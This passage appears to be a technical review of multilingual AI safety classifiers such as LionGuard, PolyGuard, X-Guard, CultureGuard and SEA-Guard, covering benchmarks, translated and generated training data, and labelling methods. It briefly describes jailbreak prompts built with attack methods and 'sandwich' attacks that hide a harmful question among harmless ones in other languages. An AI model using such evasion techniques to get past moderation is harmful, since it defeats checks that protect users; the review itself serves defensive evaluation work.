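| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 73.4 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 74.6 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 75.3 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

Llama Guard probably scores low because its categories don't match the test's. RTP-LX counts toxic language in general, but Llama Guard has no category for profanity or rudeness. Meta leaves rival guards out of its own tests because their policies differ from Llama Guard's. Language is not the main cause of the low scores, since Llama Guard 3 does almost as well in Korean, which Meta does not list as a supported language, as in English, and Llama Guard 4 does better in Korean than in English.

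Guards trained on English data vary widely in how well they work in other languages. ShieldGemma 27B scores 16 points lower in Arabic than in English, while WildGuard falls from 93.9 to 17.3.

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score within a point of each other on Indonesian, even though PolyGuard's training covered no Indonesian and Qwen3Guard's included roughly 64,000 Indonesian examples. The translated examples may have added little to the Indonesian ability the underlying Qwen models already had. The Indonesian part of the test may also be harder or have noisier labels, since both guards score lowest on Indonesian of the ten languages.

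Qwen3Guard's reported averages overstate its performance, because they use whichever mode scores better on each benchmark. Strict mode scores higher on RTP-LX, but on ToxicChat, an English test of real chatbot prompts, the 8-billion-parameter guard scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing which benchmark its users' messages will resemble. The choice also matters more outside English, where switching from strict to loose lowers the score by 40 points across 30 languages, compared with 17 points in English. This suggests that the guard often labels harmful text in those languages controversial when it would label the English equivalent unsafe.

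The response test was PolyGuard's own and covered 17 languages. In the nine languages with separate results, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode scored between 76.6 and 78.4, and PolyGuard scored between 70.4 and 77.7. Llama Guard 4 dropped from 66.4 in English to 46.8 in Arabic. Kumar and colleagues do not report results by language, but their averages on this test, 74.1 for PolyGuard and 65.7 for Llama Guard 3, almost match the Qwen team's 74.0 and 65.8. This agreement makes errors in running the guards unlikely. On prompts, Kumar and colleagues report 87.1 for PolyGuard and 68.0 for Llama Guard 3.

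*OpenGuardrails* (2025) also compares guards on RTP-LX, but its results can't serve as a second, independent measurement. Its figures for the older guards are identical to the Qwen team's, and its figures for loose mode conflict with theirs. For Qwen3Guard 4B in Korean, it lists 86.2, while the Qwen team reports 48.1.

Kumar and colleagues also tested code-mixed prompts. PolyGuard's F1 was 94.1 on a set of English attacks and 88.6 on the code-mixed version. Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80 on both, while MD Judge, another open guard, fell from 91.2 to 50.0. GPT-4o supplied the labels for this test, following Llama Guard's instructions, so the scores show only how well each guard agrees with GPT-4o's labels.

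### What translation does to a test

A translated test is useful because its content is the same in every language, so a drop in the score reflects how well the guard handles the language. The Qwen team translated the prompts of WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix, into Chinese. Llama Guard 3 fell from 76.4 in English to 70.3 in Chinese, PolyGuard from 88.1 to 87.2, and Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode from 88.9 to 88.0. Translation is also cheap, which let Kumar and colleagues produce 29,000 test items in 17 languages.

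Translated tests also keep the topics of the English originals. A guard that catches a request for bomb-making instructions in Chinese has shown that it can apply a general idea of harm in that language. It may still miss harms that no English-speaking author thought to include, as PolyGuard did when its score fell to 48.3 on the Qwen team's in-house Chinese test of political topics. Tasawong and colleagues note that translated data often leaves out Southeast Asian food, traditions, history and places, and that machine translation is poor for many of the region's languages.

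The tests also overlap with the training data and with one another, so good scores on several of them are not fully independent evidence. PolyGuard's benchmark and most of its training data come from the same English collection. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of the guard only on translations and another only on real conversations. On their benchmark the first scored 85.0 and the second 64.7, but on a group of other multilingual tests both scored about 74.6. Most of the 20-point advantage therefore seems to come from familiarity with the collection. SEALS, a Southeast Asian benchmark that Tasawong and colleagues used, is a Google Translate version of WildGuardMix that no person has verified. The Qwen team translated its Chinese tests with help from the same system it used for its training data.

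Translation can change how harmful a text is. For example, if a translation model replaces an ethnic slur in an English prompt with the group's ordinary name, the prompt may become harmless but keep its "harmful" label. A guard that correctly lets the prompt through is then marked wrong in a test, and a guard trained on the prompt learns to treat the group's name as a sign of harm, which leads to over-blocking. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that automatic translation can alter toxicity, and they did not extend PolyGuard to languages with little data because there were no good enough translation models for them. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, also points to PolyGuard's heavy reliance on machine translation and describes significant remaining gaps for languages such as Polish.

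To check their translations, Kumar and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 items per language. Quality averaged 81 out of 100, ranging from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi. The raters also labelled the English and translated versions as safe or harmful. The majority labels for the two versions agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was lower for Japanese, at 0.76. However, the same people judged both versions, so the English text may have influenced their view of the translation. They also disagreed about which texts were harmful, with an alpha of 0.46.

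The study required raters to be fluent in English and the target language, though it is unclear how many were native speakers. At ten items per rater, the Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai checks needed 75 sets of ratings, but only 10 of the 191 raters described themselves as Asian and 12 as mixed. Second-language speakers probably did much of this work, and they are less likely than native speakers to notice when a translation softens a slur.

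PolyGuard's results on Thai tweets suggest that translated tests can miss large weaknesses in a guard. Kumar and colleagues measured recall on sets of toxic text from several languages. PolyGuard, which had Thai training data, caught 85% of the toxic English text but only 46% of the toxic Thai tweets. Llama Guard 3, which officially supports Thai, caught 40% of the English and 12% of the Thai. The sets had different authors and definitions of toxicity, so language alone may not explain the gap. They also contain only toxic items, so they can't be used to measure false positive rates.

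## LionGuard, Singapore's classifier

GovTech trained LionGuard mainly on comments that Singaporeans posted in online forums. Many are in Singlish, an English creole that mixes in Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects such as Hokkien. Some Singlish insults mean nothing to outsiders. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals that comes from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India. A guard trained on text where the word referred only to the agreement could treat an abusive comment as a complaint about trade policy.

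### The first version

Foo and Khoo collected about 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on HardwareZone, a Singaporean forum, and on three Singaporean sections of Reddit. Few were harmful, partly because forum moderators often remove the most toxic comments, so a random sample would have contained few harmful examples for training. Foo and Khoo therefore drew 69,000 comments from threads with controversial topics or offensive words, and another 69,000 from the rest.

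Language models labelled all 138,000 comments. To choose the models, Foo and Khoo labelled 200 difficult comments and compared four candidates' labels with their own. They dropped Llama 2, which labelled nearly every comment unsafe, and kept GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The prompt included explanations of common Singlish slang, labelled examples, and an instruction to give a reason with each label. Foo and Khoo trained the safe-or-unsafe classifier only on the 99,597 comments on which all three models agreed.

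The classifier is simple. According to GovTech's *LionGuard* model card, it applies a ridge classifier to English embeddings from BAAI, a Chinese research institute. A ridge classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. A penalty during training keeps the weights small.

In the published version of their paper, Foo and Khoo report that LionGuard outperformed widely used moderation services on Singlish by at least 14% at telling safe comments from unsafe ones, and by up to 51% at identifying the category. But language models had labelled the test comments too, so these figures partly measure how well LionGuard reproduces those models' labels. Some categories also had very few examples, with only 82 comments labelled as encouraging self-harm and 101 as harassment.

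### Training data for LionGuard 2

Tan and colleagues trained LionGuard 2 on just 26,207 texts from three sources, including 20,333 forum comments. The comments don't look much like messages to a chatbot, so the team used GPT-4o mini to rewrite some as requests in a local style, which added 2,098 texts. One example in the model's instructions turns "your advice is garbage" into "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?" The rewriting had to preserve whether each text was safe or harmful.

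The other 3,776 texts came from public English datasets. Most were from the training set of WildGuardMix, the collection that PolyGuard's developers translated, and the rest were Reddit posts from a dataset on suicide and titles of pornographic videos. Tan and colleagues tried three more public datasets, including one of adversarial prompts in eight languages, and rejected them. They found that adding some public data lowered the classifier's F1 by as much as 30%.

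Language models again labelled the texts, but Tan and colleagues chose the models more systematically. They compared six models with six human annotators using the Alt-Test, a statistical method for judging whether a model can replace a human annotator. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini (at low reasoning effort) agreed best with the human annotators, and these three labelled every text. Tan and colleagues discarded any text on which the three disagreed, because this gave better results than a majority vote.

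Requiring agreement removes many labelling errors, but not those that all three models make. If none of them recognises a new slur, they will all label a comment containing it as safe. The rule probably also discards many borderline texts, which are the ones an operator most needs help with.

Tan and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, thinned out texts with the most common harms and discarded some safe texts to improve recall. The guard learned six categories of harm from only about 3,400 harmful texts, which made up 13% of the final set.

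LionGuard 2's developers chose some of these settings based on benchmark results. For example, they used 85% local and 15% English text because that mix gave the highest F1 across the benchmarks. LionGuard 2's scores on those benchmarks are therefore probably a little higher than they would be on text that wasn't used to design it.

### From text to scores

To check a text, LionGuard 2 sends it to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns an embedding of 3,072 numbers. Tan and colleagues leave this model unchanged and train only a small network that takes the embedding as input. The network has two shared layers followed by seven groups of outputs, called heads. One head classifies the text as safe or unsafe overall, and the other six each cover one category: hateful content, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. The trained network takes up only 3.2 megabytes.

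Four of the categories have two levels of severity. For hateful content, Level 1 is discriminatory language, such as a derogatory generalisation about a religion, and Level 2 is hate speech that encourages or justifies harm. Each of these heads has two outputs:

p1 = P(the text is at Level 1 or above)

p2 = P(the text is at Level 2)

with 0 ≤ p2 ≤ p1 ≤ 1

Suppose someone posts a comment stereotyping foreign workers, and the hateful head gives p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.3. The probability that the comment isn't hateful is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The probability that it is discriminatory but not hate speech is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the probability that it is hate speech is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5 for both outputs, LionGuard 2 flags the comment at Level 1 only. One operator might block everything at Level 1, while another might block only Level 2 and send Level 1 to a human moderator.

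The ordering matters because any hate speech also counts as discriminatory. If p2 were 0.9 and p1 only 0.8, the probability of Level 1 alone would be −0.1, which is impossible. Even with the right ordering, operators shouldn't read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance, because Tan and colleagues changed the balance of safe and harmful texts in the training data, and a classifier's scores depend on that balance.

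The published results don't show whether the second output works for every category. On RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark that Tan and her co-authors also built, LionGuard 2 has an F1 of 48.8 for Level 2 sexual content and 59.1 for Level 2 misconduct. For Level 2 hateful content and self-harm, the results include scores for several other guards but not for LionGuard 2. An operator who wants to block hate speech but allow milder remarks would need to test the second output first.

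Computing the embedding takes up almost all of LionGuard's processing time. On a single CPU, the embedding step handles about 250 tokens a second and the classifier about 15,000. Tan and colleagues report a combined speed of about 300 tokens a second, which can't be right if every text must go through the embedding step first. They note that batching texts or storing embeddings for reuse would make the guard much faster.

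### Local data against public data

The most informative experiment varied the training data and kept the network the same. LionGuard 2 had an average F1 of 80.3% when trained only on authentic Singaporean comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5% when trained on both.

This is good evidence that training on local text matters a great deal for a guard that will read local text. But the gap may exaggerate the effect. Most of the tests Tan and colleagues used are Singaporean, which favours Singaporean training data. The final training set also contains more than five local comments for every public English text, so if the separate runs had similar proportions, the English run had less training data.

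Machine translation did not provide a substitute. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil, and adding the translations lowered F1. They published these results for the Tamil parts of three Singaporean benchmarks:

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final mix, 85% Singlish and 15% English | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
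| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

A guard trained on Singlish alone did far better in Tamil than one trained on Tamil translations. After reading some of the translations, Tan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o mini had either removed the toxicity or misunderstood the context, which would leave some translations mislabeled.

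Kumar and colleagues found that poor translations did PolyGuard little harm. The two results may differ because PolyGuard's source texts were in standard English, whereas Singlish slang is hard to translate even for people who speak both languages. Tan and colleagues also tried only one translation model, so their result is a reason for caution about translated slang but doesn't rule out translation in general.

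The Tamil results also suggest that public English data is more useful than the averages imply. Adding it to the Singlish data raised Tamil F1 by 16 to 42 points, depending on the benchmark, while average F1 in the other experiment rose by only 1.2 points. The difference could arise if scores in other languages fell, or if the average excludes the Tamil tests or comes from runs with different settings.

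LionGuard 2's training data contains Chinese, Malay and Tamil only where they occur naturally in Singlish, but the classifier scores 97.4 in Chinese and 92.1 in Malay on SGHateCheck, a hate speech test. A multilingual embedding model tends to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, whatever language they are in, so a classifier trained to recognise a threat in Singlish can often recognise one in Malay without any Malay training examples.

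### A small classifier against a fine-tuned guard

Before settling on this design, Tan and colleagues compared it with two larger models that they fine-tuned on about 31,000 Singlish sentences. The first was Llama Guard 3, which they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The second was Arctic, an open embedding model from Snowflake, which they fine-tuned together with a set of classifier heads.

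| Model | F1 on GovTech's own test | F1 on RabakBench Singlish | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings with small classifier | 82.9 | 85.8 | 60 seconds on a CPU |
| Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA | 82.1 | 89.8 | 16 hours on an A100 GPU |
| Arctic with small classifier | 74.1 | 67.3 | 3 hours on a T4 GPU |

The small classifier and the fine-tuned Llama Guard did about equally well on GovTech's own test, and Llama Guard was four points better on RabakBench. The small classifier was much faster to train, although the 60 seconds can't include embedding the sentences one by one. At 250 tokens a second, a minute covers only 15,000 tokens, or about half a token per sentence. But the developer has to embed each text only once and can then retrain the classifier many times, which is useful when the guard needs updating for new slang.

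Without local training, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 55.2 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, and fine-tuning in the experiment raised that by nearly 35 points. Much of LionGuard's advantage over general guards therefore seems to come from its data. A developer with similar data could get much the same advantage by fine-tuning an open-weight guard and running it on their own hardware. However, an 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama Guard 3 needs far more computation than LionGuard, both for training and for each text it checks.

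### Choosing an embedding model

With the network's design fixed, the choice of embedding model made a large difference. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on embeddings from six models. These are the F1 scores for five of them:

| Embedding model | GovTech's own test | RabakBench Singlish | RabakBench Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 77.0 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
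| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 3.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 63.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 64.3 | 44.6 | 41.7 |

OpenAI's embeddings did best on all three. Tan and colleagues suggest that these embeddings capture finer differences in meaning because they are longer, with 3,072 numbers compared with 1,024 or 1,536. Length alone doesn't explain the results, since Cohere's newer model has longer embeddings than its older one and did worse on every test. The developers may also have tuned the training data with OpenAI's embeddings in mind, since they used them to find near-duplicates, for example.

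Tan and colleagues report two further RabakBench scores for OpenAI's embeddings, 87.8 and 78.4, but their tables disagree about which language each score belongs to. The comparison of embeddings lists 87.8 for Chinese and 78.4 for Malay, while the main results list the reverse. One of the two sets of column headings must be wrong, and the contradiction appears in both the preprint and the version published at the EMNLP conference. OpenAI leads in both languages either way, because no other model scored above 67.9 in either.

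The row for the sixth model, Alibaba's small open Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, is less trustworthy. Its Chinese, Malay and Tamil scores (67.9, 60.9 and 56.4) are identical to those of Cohere's older model, which suggests a copying mistake. Its score on GovTech's main internal test is 87.2, ten points above OpenAI's, although Tan and colleagues write that OpenAI's model had the highest F1. A developer who hopes to avoid OpenAI can't judge Qwen3 from these figures and would have to repeat the test.

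### Weak Tamil and conflicting outputs

Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages, and LionGuard 2 supports it only partially. It scored between 64.5 and 71.5 in Tamil on the three benchmarks, but did much worse on test cases that native speakers wrote to make it fail. It classified 40.7% of the 108 Tamil cases correctly. Because 72 of them were harmful, a guard that flagged every text would have got 66.7% right. LionGuard 2's accuracy was 85.5% in Chinese and 79.5% in Malay.

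Every embedding model Tan and colleagues tried was weak in Tamil, including one built for the language. They plan to look for better Tamil data and other ways of splitting Tamil into tokens. Until performance in Tamil improves, an agency whose users write in Tamil would need another guard for those messages.

LionGuard 2's scores can also conflict, because the overall safe-or-unsafe head and the category heads produce them separately. Tan and colleagues measured this on about 43,000 texts from five benchmarks. In 4.19% of cases, the overall head flagged a text that no category head flagged, and in 0.70%, a category head flagged a text that the overall head passed. An operator who blocks a message that only the overall head flagged can't tell the user what was wrong with it.

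These averages understate the problem for Singlish. Almost three-quarters of the texts came from BeaverTails, an English benchmark, and on the Singlish part of RabakBench the heads' outputs conflicted in 10.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues call the mismatch conservative and claim that it lets no harmful text through. That claim is too strong, because an operator who relies only on the overall head will let through the 0.70% of texts that only a category head flagged, and some of those may well be harmful. Using the highest category score as the overall verdict would remove the contradictions, but the developers kept the separate head because it improved performance.

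### Depending on someone else's embeddings

The trained classifier works only with the OpenAI embedding model it was trained on. Each of its weights applies to a particular position in that model's list of 3,072 numbers, and another model's numbers mean something different. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have to retrain and retest LionGuard 2 if OpenAI changes the model. If OpenAI withdrew it, GovTech would have to switch to another embedding model, and the comparison of embeddings suggests that accuracy could fall considerably.

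Using LionGuard 2 can also compromise privacy. Anyone can download its classifier, but the code on the demonstration page, GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard*, sends each text to OpenAI before the classifier runs. An agency might run an adapted national model on its own servers to keep citizens' messages there, but a guard that uses this code would still send those messages to a company abroad.

Two later versions use different embeddings. LionGuard 2.1 gets them from Google's gemini-embedding-001. This gives operators an alternative if OpenAI's service is unavailable or unsuitable, but they still have to send their texts to a foreign company's online service. In June 2026, 2.1 was the highest version number on GovTech's list of released models.

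LionGuard 2-lite uses EmbeddingGemma, a Google model with about 300 million parameters that operators download and run themselves. No text has to leave the operator's machines, and Google can't change or withdraw the operator's copy of the model. The code adds a short instruction to each text to ask for embeddings suited to classification. According to Tan and colleagues' release list, 2-lite's classifier has 259,000 parameters, compared with 849,000 for 2 and 2.1. It is probably smaller because EmbeddingGemma produces shorter embeddings.

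The demonstration page offers the three versions without comparison scores, and EmbeddingGemma was not among the six models in the earlier comparison. The two open models with reliable results there, BGE-M3 and Arctic, scored 36 and 44 points below OpenAI's on Singlish. EmbeddingGemma may be better than either, but an agency that chooses 2-lite for privacy should first run its own labelled messages through both 2-lite and LionGuard 2 and count the harmful ones each misses.

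Developers elsewhere can reuse the method more easily than the data. GovTech has released the classifiers and the roughly 2,100 rewritten chatbot requests, but it keeps the full training set private because of copyright and users' privacy. Outsiders so can't exactly repeat the experiments on local and public data, and a developer in another country would have to collect and label forum comments from that country.

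## Translated, adapted and generated training data for regional guards

Developers who don't have a collection of local comments like GovTech's usually start from English safety datasets or from a language model that already works in the region's languages. They can translate the English data, translate each user's message into English, adapt the English examples to another culture, or generate new examples with a model.

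### Translating English safety data

Translating the data takes the least work. For *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) collected 29,604 English prompts and used Google Translate to translate them into nine languages: Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Of the English prompts, 18,846 were safe, 8,959 were unsafe and 1,799 were jailbreaks, which they made by applying nine attack methods to harmful questions. With the English originals, the dataset has 296,040 prompts.

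They trained on only 5% of these, or about 1,480 English prompts, each in ten languages, and kept 90% for testing. All versions of a prompt stayed in the same portion, so no test prompt was a translation of a training prompt. They used LoRA to fine-tune SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter chat model for Southeast Asian languages. Before training, SeaLLM caught 15% of the harmful prompts. Afterwards it caught 97% with a precision of 99%, for an F1 of 98. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored less than a point lower.

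An F1 of 98 is surprisingly high for a guard that learned from so few distinct prompts, and the sources of those prompts may explain it. All the safe prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and all the harmful ones come from other datasets, so a guard can do well on the test by learning what Alpaca prompts look like. The test has few harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as drug treatment or a past massacre, so the 99% precision is weak evidence of how rarely the guard would over-block in real use.

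The test also shows that language was only part of the problem for older guards. Llama Guard 3 caught 58.8% of the unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in the other nine languages, a drop of about nine points. It missed 41% even in English, perhaps because its harm categories differ from the dataset's.

Shan and Yang acknowledge that translation errors may affect their results. To address this, they used the same translation service throughout and published the process, but they describe no check by people who speak the languages. Tasawong and colleagues describe SEALS, a benchmark from this project, as a translation of WildGuardMix, but Shan and Yang list six other English datasets as its sources.

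### Translating the message instead

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) detects the language of a text and, if it isn't English, uses a translation model to translate it into English. An English guard with 3 billion parameters then writes out its reasoning, followed by a verdict and any violated categories. With this design, a developer needs safety labels only in English, but every non-English message has to pass through an extra model.

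A jury of language models and moderation tools labeled about 100,000 English texts, and a text counted as unsafe if at least two of the judges marked it so. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that existing translation models had been trained on little harmful text and might translate it badly, so they fine-tuned mBART-50, an open translation model, on such text. They took about 39,000 English answers that an uncensored model had given to harmful prompts and used Google's service to translate them into 132 languages. They then trained mBART-50 on the resulting five million pairs to translate from those languages into English. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 for languages it already supported and from 3.6 to 19.1 for new ones.

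The main test used translations of the same 500 answers in every language. X-Guard classified 97.2% correctly in English and 70.4% in the other languages, where flagging every text would have given about 55%. The share of unsafe texts it caught fell from 96% in English to 65% in the other languages, and the share of safe texts it wrongly flagged rose from 1% to 23%. Since the guard itself always receives English text, the loss of accuracy must come from the translations or from language detection.

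The loss also occurred in languages with plenty of data. In French, X-Guard was right 70.4% of the time and Llama Guard 3 87.2%, though in Hindi X-Guard led by 85.0% to 72.8%. Llama Guard had little trouble with the French texts, so X-Guard's translator probably caused the gap. Upadhayay and Behzadan attribute the low scores in several languages to translation failures, and think that extending the translator from 50 languages to 132 may have made it worse in all languages.

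Tasawong and colleagues also ran X-Guard on the general prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench, their Southeast Asian test. F1 was 83.2 in English, between 70.9 and 79.2 in six Southeast Asian languages, and 53.1 in a seventh, Tagalog. The false positive rate stayed between 14.7% and 17.5%, so X-Guard scored lower outside English mainly because it missed more harmful text. GovTech's translations of Singlish may have failed in the same way.

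Translating first does help against "sandwich" attacks, in which the user hides a harmful question between harmless ones in other languages. X-Guard, which translates the questions one at a time, correctly classified 83 of 100 such prompts, compared with 62 for Llama Guard 3. These prompts are easier to handle than Singlish, which mixes languages within a sentence. Upadhayay and Behzadan warn that X-Guard struggles with slang and idioms, and call it more of a proof of concept than a finished product.

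### Rewriting English data for each culture

A good translation of an American example is still about America. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried to fix this by rewriting such examples from the company's English safety dataset before translating them.

A language model first separated examples tied to a particular culture from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house. GPT-4o agreed with 95% of its decisions. Another model, Mixtral 8x22B, then rewrote the cultural examples in English for each target culture, changing details such as names, places, food and festivals. For India, a request for another joke about Jews might become one about Sikhs. The team chose Mixtral partly because it doesn't refuse to rewrite harmful text.

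Four models then voted on whether each rewritten example was safe, and Joshi and colleagues kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label. They used Google Translate to translate the remaining examples into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. To catch translations that had changed a text's safety, they translated each one back into English and had an English guard label it. If this label differed from the guard's label for the English text before translation, they discarded the example. A language model also scored the translations for accuracy and fluency, with a low pass mark so that few examples would be lost. The finished dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English.

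The vote on rewritten examples limits what a guard can learn from them. Suppose Mixtral turns a harmless joke about a president into a joke about the Thai king, which can be a crime in Thailand. If the four models know this, they label the joke unsafe and the example is dropped. Otherwise, it stays in the training data as safe, so the guard doesn't learn the Thai rule in either case. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed harm taxonomy and rewriting in English may miss harms specific to a culture.

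The rewriting was also often shallow. GPT-4o rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the team found that Mixtral sometimes returned a text unchanged or made only superficial changes.

The guards they trained on this data all started from Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect of each stage is easier to isolate than in most developers' reports. These are average F1 scores over eight multilingual test results:

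| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English only (NVIDIA's earlier guard) | 64.22 |
| Translated | 81.69 |
| Rewritten for each culture, then translated | 82.78 |
| The same, plus generated jailbreaks | 83.12 |
| The same, plus jailbreaks and further quality filtering | 84.17 |

Training on translated data raised the guard's score by 17 points over the English-only guard, and cultural rewriting added only 1.1 more. More than 80% of the 1.1-point gain came from two of the eight results, one of them on PolyGuard's benchmark, which was translated from English. On RTP-LX, which human translators adapted to cover culturally specific toxic language, the score fell by half a point with the rewritten data. The rewriting may have helped mainly by making the training data more varied, and the tests don't show that the guard learned much about each culture.

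English-only training may even have made the model a worse guard. On prompts from the team's own nine-language test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.6 without guard training, and the English-only guard built from it scored 63.9. The two may have received different instructions, which could explain part of the gap.

The team also trained versions on different numbers of languages and tested them in 17. On prompts from the team's own test, F1 was 79.1 with two training languages (English and Hindi), 84.3 with four (adding Arabic and Japanese) and 85.3 with twelve. A few very different languages gave most of the benefit. Thai was the only Southeast Asian language in this test, so the finding may not hold for Khmer or Burmese.

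NVIDIA released the final version as Nemotron Safety Guard. According to NVIDIA's model card, *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), operators can add harm categories that were not in the training data by describing them in the instruction, much as they can with Llama Guard. A Thai agency could describe the law on insulting the king, for example. The card includes no test of how well the guard applies a category it has never seen.

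### How SEA-Guard's developers generate prompts

Tasawong and colleagues started from a list of Southeast Asian topics instead of English examples. Each prompt for SEA-Guard begins as a short requirement with four parts:

- one of seven countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand or Vietnam
- one of 53 topics, such as festivals, ghosts, taxation, minority rights or territorial disputes
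- one of eight uses, such as asking for advice or writing a social media post
- one of three labels: safe, sensitive or harmful

There are 8,904 possible combinations. To keep the dataset balanced, the program picks each value with a probability inversely proportional to how often it has already picked that value. If it has picked Thailand 100 times and Myanmar 50 times, Myanmar is twice as likely as Thailand to come next.

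One requirement was for sensitive prompts about religious food prohibitions in Singapore, phrased as requests for recommendations. A language model expanded it into a page of guidelines, under which the writer had to mention real neighbourhoods, dishes and festivals, keep each prompt between 20 and 80 words, and cover three levels of sensitivity. One example prompt is a question about what to serve at a buffet for Vesak Day, a Buddhist festival.

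Tasawong and colleagues give two reasons for this extra step. Detailed guidelines may produce more varied prompts than a one-line requirement. The guidelines also make refusals less likely, because a model that often refuses a direct instruction to write harmful prompts is more likely to follow a step-by-step procedure.

Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B, one of AI Singapore's adapted models, then wrote the prompts. For each requirement, it wrote one prompt in English and one in a local language from the perspective of each of six personas, making 12 prompts. The personas were a foreigner living in or visiting the country and locals from five generations, the youngest aged 6 to 12. A model also paraphrased the prompts so that the guard wouldn't learn to rely on particular wordings. Four models, including SEA-LION, then answered the prompts to provide responses for training the guard.

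### Ten votes for each label

A model labelled every prompt and response ten times, reasoning afresh each time. Because the model samples its words with some randomness, it can reach a different verdict on each pass. The five possible verdicts have evenly spaced values: safe (0), safe-sensitive (0.25), sensitive (0.5), sensitive-harmful (0.75) and harmful (1). The severity of a text is the average value of its verdicts:

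severity = Σ (value of the verdict × share of the ten passes that gave it)

A text with a severity below 0.33 gets the label "safe", one above 0.66 gets "harmful", and anything in between gets "sensitive". Suppose two passes say safe-sensitive, five say sensitive and three say sensitive-harmful:

severity = (2 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75) / 10 = 5.25 / 10 = 0.525

The text is therefore labelled "sensitive". However, averaging can give this label both to borderline texts and to texts on which the model's passes disagree. If five passes labelled a text safe and five labelled it harmful, the severity would be 0.5 and the label would again be "sensitive", even though no pass had chosen that label.

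To find out whether the repetition was worth the cost, Tasawong and colleagues had the SEA-LION model label SEA-SafeguardBench with different numbers of passes. These are its average AUPRC scores:

| Method | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 77.8 | 50.1 |
| One pass | 79.8 | 70.6 |
| Ten passes | 82.7 | 72.7 |
| Forty passes | 83.2 | 73.1 |

For responses, the first reasoning pass brought most of the improvement, and nine more added about two points. The extra passes helped more for prompts. Going from ten passes to forty gained half a point or less on either, so stopping at ten was sensible.

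### Filters and human checks

Tasawong and colleagues discarded a prompt if its label differed from the one requested, if it concerned the wrong country, or if both its topic and its use were wrong. About a million examples per language remained. They checked country, topic and use only in the English version of each prompt and applied the result to its local-language partner, so these checks couldn't catch a local version that differed in meaning from the English.

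Generated data can also contain giveaways. For example, models often phrase safe prompts as questions and harmful ones as commands, and a guard could learn this pattern and ignore the meaning. To find such examples, the team used a bag-of-words model, which registers only the words a text contains and ignores their order. The model gives each word a weight for each label:

weight = p(word, label) × log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

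Here p(word, label) is the share of examples that contain the word and have the label. Suppose half of all examples are harmful and 10% contain the word "write". If "write" had nothing to do with the label, 5% of all examples would be harmful and contain it, the fraction in brackets would be 1, and the weight would be 0. If the actual share is 9%, the weight is 0.09 × log(0.09 / 0.05), or about 0.05, so the word counts as evidence of harm.

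The model adds up the weights of the words in an example to predict its label. In each round, the team removed the 0.2% of examples whose labels the model predicted correctly with the most confidence, then recalculated the weights. This reduced the dataset from a million examples per language to 870,000. The eight languages are Burmese, English, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

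Thirty-two native speakers each reviewed 100 examples; all were graduate students who had grown up in the countries concerned. They rated 79.5% of the examples as good, with correct labels and natural writing. Another 12.3% had correct labels but borderline writing, and 8.2% had poor labels and poor writing. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the generated text sometimes switched between Burmese, Thai and English.

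If the sample is representative, an average of about 72,000 of the 870,000 examples per language are poor, and the Burmese figure is higher. Ten people checked the Indonesian examples, but only two each checked the Thai and Tagalog ones. The Burmese result also points to a weakness of the whole method, since generated text is worst in the generator's weakest languages, which are often the ones with the least human-written data.

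### More data and other data

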